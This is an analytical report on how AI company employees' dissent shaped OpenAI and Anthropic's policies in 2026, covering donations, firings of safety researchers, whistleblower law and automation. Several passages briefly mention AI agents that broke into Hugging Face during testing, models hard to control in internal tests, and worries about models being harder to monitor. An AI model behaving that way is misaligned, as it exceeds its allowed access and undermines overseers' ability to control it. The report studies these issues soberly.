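Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticized the fund. At the end of September 2026, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal messages and credits the employees with his decision. Brockman also faced an intense public backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super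 PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), so the pressure did not come only from staff. But he announced his decision to them, which suggests that their opinion mattered to him.

The practical effect was small. The Brockmans had already given the first $25 million, according to a Reuters report summarized in Chinese in 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with their firm, had given another $50 million, and the fund was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI described the Brockmans' gift as personal. If it was, the employees changed how one executive spent his own money, and the fund could continue without that money.

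The two state bills are closer to company policy. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and then, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company welcomed internal debate but based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology and how fast that technology was improving. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and to the summer's safety incidents. According to these people, the executives had concluded that some regulation was inevitable and wanted to influence what it required.

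These other pressures could explain most of the change. At about the same time, Brockman signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that also committed OpenAI to work with independent auditors. OpenAI had therefore accepted audits in a setting where its researchers had much less influence. But a voluntary promise constrains a company less than a law does, and the late switch in California suggests that OpenAI's managers were still undecided about legislation. Complaints from researchers they needed to keep may well have affected their decision. If the researchers had said nothing, OpenAI would probably still have come to support some state regulation, but perhaps not these bills or not in time.

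The people who describe the researchers as powerful also have motives for doing so. The employees were claiming a success. A source close to the Trump administration, who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, was blaming them for positions the administration disliked. Harold Agnew and Hugh DeWitt, also on opposite sides, had agreed that the American weapons laboratories changed President Carter's mind about a test ban. A White House official contradicted the source, telling Curi that OpenAI had been an excellent partner and citing the voluntary agreement.

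The claim about the Pentagon is the hardest to assess. Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Defense Department after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Curi writes that researchers then made it harder for the company to reach a deal, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed public letters at critical points in their companies' dealings with the government. She does not describe any term that Anthropic rejected because of its staff.

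Amodei had publicly defended the same limits, so he might have held out even if no one at Anthropic had objected to a deal. His employees may still have made it harder for him to compromise, since some of them had joined because of the company's reputation for caution. Their influence on other matters was limited. Around the time of the dispute, Anthropic also removed a core safety commitment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

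### How AI researchers compare with the Manhattan Project's scientists

Several people who signed the July statement compared AI to nuclear physics. Gao wrote that AI improving itself could resemble a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the competition to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

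Posner writes from outside the industry, as director of a center on business and human rights at New York University. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, he says the Manhattan Project's scientists were deeply worried almost from the beginning. They could see that the science was moving faster than society's ability to set limits, but felt powerless to impose any. He thinks AI researchers are now raising similar alarms.

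Posner makes the atomic scientists sound more troubled than most of them were. The Chicago scientists did not seriously consider the bomb's consequences until 1944, and Rotblat thought most of his Los Alamos colleagues were content to leave such questions to others. Posner is more convincing about what the atomic scientists have in common with AI researchers. In both groups, people who understood a technology's dangers helped build it because they feared what would happen if somebody else built it first.

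AI researchers have more power than the scientists he describes. Szilard could not publish his petition, but Coxon needed nobody's permission to reach 100 million people. A leading AI researcher can also move to a competitor and probably be paid more, an option Manhattan Project physicists lacked because there was no other American bomb project. Companies can still punish dissent, and the day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. But companies have to worry more about losing people than General Leslie Groves did.

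Some researchers also run AI companies, which gives them authority that Szilard lacked. Amodei, for example, can order his company to stop training a model, but he signed a statement acknowledging how hard it is for any company to slow down alone. President Truman could have stopped the American bomb with a single order in 1945, but nobody can do the same with AI because several companies in at least two countries are developing it.

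### Whether dissent has slowed AI development

The table sorts the main results by what changed. The last column is a judgement about whether each result would have happened if the employees had kept quiet.

| Result | What changed | Part that staff played |
|---|---|---|
| Google left Project Maven, 2018 | Policy; others continued the work | Decisive |
| Google ruled out AI for weapons, 2018–2025 | Policy, later reversed | Decisive at first |
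| OpenAI reinstated Altman, 2023 | Who ran the company | Decisive |
| Amodei called for a slowdown, September 2026 | Words | Affected the timing |
| Brockman dropped his second donation, September 2026 | An executive's political spending | Probably large |
| OpenAI backed two state bills, 2026 | Policy | Some |
| Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon stalled, 2026 | Policy | Unclear |
| OpenAI paused training, summer 2026 | Development, briefly | Probably small |
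| Anthropic delayed pretraining of a model, 2026 | Development | Unclear |

The results near the bottom matter most for the speed of AI, and the employees' influence on them is the least certain. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to concern among researchers. But within days of the July statement, Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause. The break-in would have been a good reason to stop even if nobody had signed the statement.

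The pause was also short. On 28 August, less than six weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time. A month earlier, its chief scientist had signed a statement about the possible need to buy time.

The US government had a more visible effect on the companies' plans that summer than their employees did. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions determined who could use finished models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

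Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, points out that the two companies still kept training more powerful systems after the calls for a slowdown in September, even though they did not need Trump's approval to slow their own work. Amodei would presumably reply that slowing down alone does little good. In November he published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. After the company sold shares to the public that month, he wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe.

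For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had become so powerful, and so hard to control in internal tests, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources were anonymous and chose to speak to a reporter, so they may be more worried than their colleagues, and the report does not show what share of the staff agrees with them.

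Both companies answered that they were already being careful. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models even when this was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to do more work on security. The delay is the best evidence that caution has changed development itself, but Anthropic did not say how long it lasted or whether employees had asked for it. Even without dissent, a company might have done the same to keep its model from being stolen.

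The employees Mills describes also disagree about what their companies should do. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only limited products based on them. This would protect the public from misuse but let training continue. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research model that OpenAI had never planned to sell.

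When some researchers want to stop training and others think the problem is solvable, an AI executive can cite whichever side agrees with the company's plans, as Truman could when scientists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb.

The disagreement also makes it hard for researchers to use their scarcity as leverage. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because they had one demand and nearly all of them threatened to leave over it. The people who signed the July statement made no threat. Coxon left alone, while Hubinger and Marks agreed with him but stayed. If most of the pretraining researchers at both companies refused to begin another model until a safety test was in place, they could probably cause a serious delay, but they would first have to agree on the test.

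## How AI companies can dismiss, restrict or replace dissenting researchers

Researchers at different companies who wanted to jointly refuse work would have to discuss their employers' systems with outsiders, which an employer can treat as a breach of confidentiality. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them the problem was how they dealt with outside safety organizations.

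### What OpenAI and the three researchers say

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on the same investigation and was also trying to arrange an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can check it for signs of bad behaviour, but some new designs make the reasoning harder to check. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July statement popularised.

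OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They write that OpenAI was still drafting its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported his work.

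Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the three also deny a rumour that they leaked information to *The Information*, a technology news site. On 1 September, the site had published an article about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

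Nobody denies that Korbak talked to METR or that Wang opened the email. Much of the dispute is about whether the rules allowed them to. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, without connecting the firings with METR. But in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the mishandling went beyond the fired employees' work with an outside evaluator. The word "beyond" suggests that this work was part of the complaint, which partly supports Korbak's account. He says he got no details and nothing in writing.

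The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the voluntary White House agreement on outside auditors. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, treats this as proof that companies can't police themselves. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it would also fit an inquiry that began with the September leak and found other breaches.

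The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI fired them for their views. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel case private, but outsiders then can't check the charge. If Korbak is right that the rules were still changing, managers could have found a violation in almost any close cooperation with an investigator.

### Effects on the remaining staff

The three wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and said the company did not fire people for raising concerns.

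There is little later evidence either way. The claim of fear comes from three people with a grievance, though they had worked closely with the colleagues they describe. They also worried that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR. Three weeks later, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reported critical findings from a test METR had carried out with deep access to the company. OpenAI had therefore not stopped METR from publishing criticism. The report is weaker evidence about future access, because the test covered the monitoring system as it stood in July.

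Outsiders would find this kind of fear hard to detect, because an employee who decides not to send METR a document leaves no record. Similarly, nobody can count the advisers who kept quiet after Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The blogger thezvi discusses Aschenbrenner's later account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document that he had checked for secrets and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. He described this as normal practice at the time. Korbak and Balesni defend themselves in nearly the same way. If all of them are telling the truth, OpenAI left an important rule unclear for more than two years.

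In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called false. These cases are too few and too different to prove a policy of punishing dissent, but a reasonable fear of similar treatment can be enough to keep colleagues from speaking up.

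### Robinson's resignation and the nuclear plant comparison

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained why in The Atlantic. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes his proposal that AI companies run like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can cause a disaster.

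OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had also just cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation is evidence of caution, but testing a model before launch doesn't fully answer Robinson's criticism. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, so a decision not to launch them could not have prevented the break-in.

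Robinson's comparison also bears on dissent, because American nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site, and federal law protects plant employees who report safety problems. An engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe can therefore tell someone with the authority to shut it down. AI companies could copy the plants' backup systems and careful planning without giving their researchers anyone with similar authority to tell.

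### Exit agreements and shares

AI companies can use contracts to restrict what employees say. Confidentiality terms forbid employees to reveal company information, and non-disparagement terms forbid them to criticize the company, even if the criticism uses only public information.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so they could not explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI forecasting and governance, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and OpenAI released most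 former employees from the agreement.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter demanding a "right to warn" about AI risks. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered risk and to support open criticism. According to The Hill, they said ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

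Some of what they wanted has since happened. Fortune (2024) reported that in August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, publicly accused the company of arguing in bad faith against a California safety bill. By September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic could say publicly that his employer had no plan for aligning a superintelligence without losing his job. California has also limited companies' use of contracts to silence some safety staff.

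Confidentiality rules have changed much less. Employees can now criticize their companies fairly freely, but they usually can't publish the internal results that would support the criticism. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, including from spies and competitors, and publishing a test that shows a model is dangerous may also reveal how the company built it.

Shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company even when no contract clause forbids it. Employees usually earn shares over several years, and those who resign or are dismissed lose any not yet earned. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, employees generally need its permission to sell, and anything that damages the company also reduces their savings. But a researcher who has already sold several million dollars' worth can afford to resign. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 should therefore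 weaken its financial hold on staff, but only once they are free to sell.

### What the law protects in December 2026

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. It addresses the problem the 2024 letter described by protecting some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law. The table compares it with the other main protections and with a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025.

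| Law or bill | Who it covers | Protected reports | Remedy for the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53, to state or federal authorities, managers or colleagues able to investigate | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees; damages are disputed |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53, to authorities or managers | Lawsuit over retaliation |
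| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law and serious public dangers, to federal authorities, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or authorities, and in limited cases to the public | Set by national law; the employer must show that a dismissal had another cause |

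SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anyone at a company may report violations of the law, but only the safety staff in the first row are protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear who belongs to this group, and that the law applies only to people with employment contracts under California law.

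Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but a final amendment removed most of them. A pretraining researcher who notices something alarming may therefore have to persuade a colleague in safety to report it, or report it without the bill's protection. Employees of outside evaluators such as METR are not covered either. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that such organizations are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives as company staff.

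SB 53 probably would not have protected Korbak and Balesni for the conduct they describe. As safety staff, they would have a good claim to be covered employees. But in the text published by Counsel Stack, the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, not to METR, a rival company or a newspaper. They would have to show that OpenAI retaliated because they had warned a manager or an official about a catastrophic danger, and their letter describes authorized work with outsiders.

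Lawyers also disagree about what a successful employee could win. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) says employees can recover damages for any harm, plus legal fees, and that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press says the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and expects long, expensive litigation over what relief is available. The difference matters to a researcher whose unvested shares may be worth several million dollars. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than some of these companies pay a single researcher in a year.

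The federal bill would cover more people and offer stronger remedies. The EU rules also cover more people, and they make the employer prove its reason for a disputed dismissal. But they protect reports of broken rules, not of dangers that no rule covers, and they may not help much if the employee works in San Francisco. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares, because US law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors. A researcher who thought the company was misleading investors about a model's safety could use this protection.

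The SAFE AI Act, a separate proposal in Congress that is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). This might help by giving employees someone to talk to. SB 53 already protects reports to federal authorities, so safety staff in California could probably speak to such an evaluator without the risk Korbak took in speaking to METR.

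### How automation changes the cost of losing researchers

Legal protection matters less to researchers whose employer badly needs them, because the company already has reason not to fire them. AI may be reducing companies' need for researchers. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

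The figure for code overstates how much of the research Claude can do without people, since engineers still direct and review the work. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, but the rise is steep.

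*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) also found a large effect. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other researchers can't fully check the conclusion.

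The delay a walkout causes equals the share of critical work withdrawn multiplied by the time needed to replace it. Suppose researchers do all the critical work on a company's next model, and 40% of them leave. If their work is typical of what the model needs and replacing them takes ten months, the company runs at 60% of its normal speed for those ten months. It completes six months' work and ends up four months behind.

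| Hypothetical company | Critical work withdrawn | Time to replace it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers do all the critical work | 40% | 10 months | 4 months |
| AI does half of it | 20% | 10 months | 2 months |
| AI does half and also halves the replacement time | 20% | 5 months | 1 month |
| AI does half, but researchers must approve every step | 40% | 10 months | 4 months |

In the second row, AI does half the work and the people who leave did 40% of the rest, so the same walkout causes half the delay. If AI did 26% of the work, as in Anthropic's August estimate, the delay would be about three months. The last row is an exception because AI there cannot proceed without human approval, so losing 40% of the people who approve its work slows everything by 40%, however much of the work AI does.

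The calculation also depends on management keeping the approval step. A company under pressure after a walkout could let AI systems proceed with less review. This would shorten the delay but make the work more dangerous, so the walkout might worsen the carelessness that the researchers left to protest.

Strong evidence still suggests that companies need their best people. In January Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta were offering AI researchers large share packages, some of which the researchers could cash in within months. A former OpenAI researcher said the company was using "insane packages" to lure back people who had left for the start-up Thinking Machines. These offers came before most of the automation Anthropic describes, but in October the OpenAI investor who spoke to Axios still thought executives had to work to keep top researchers.

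Companies can use high pay to replace researchers who leave, so high pay is not simply a sign of researchers' leverage. OpenAI could rebuild a team by hiring from a smaller competitor, which would shorten the ten months in the illustration without adding any researchers to the industry. This would be much less effective if people left several leading companies at once, because those companies would all be bidding for the same few replacements.

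Automation could make some individuals harder to replace. When an engineer who directs AI agents producing 45 times as much code leaves, the company loses far more output, at least until someone else can direct the agents equally well. The people with the most influence over a company may become a small group who choose experiments and judge results, while researchers whose work AI can do lose most of their influence. A small group can agree on a demand more easily than a thousand people can, but an employer can also afford to make each member a very generous offer.

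If AI agents take over more of the testing and analysis, there will also be fewer employees with first-hand knowledge of dangers they could report. Korbak could discuss the Hugging Face break-in with METR because he had worked on the investigation.
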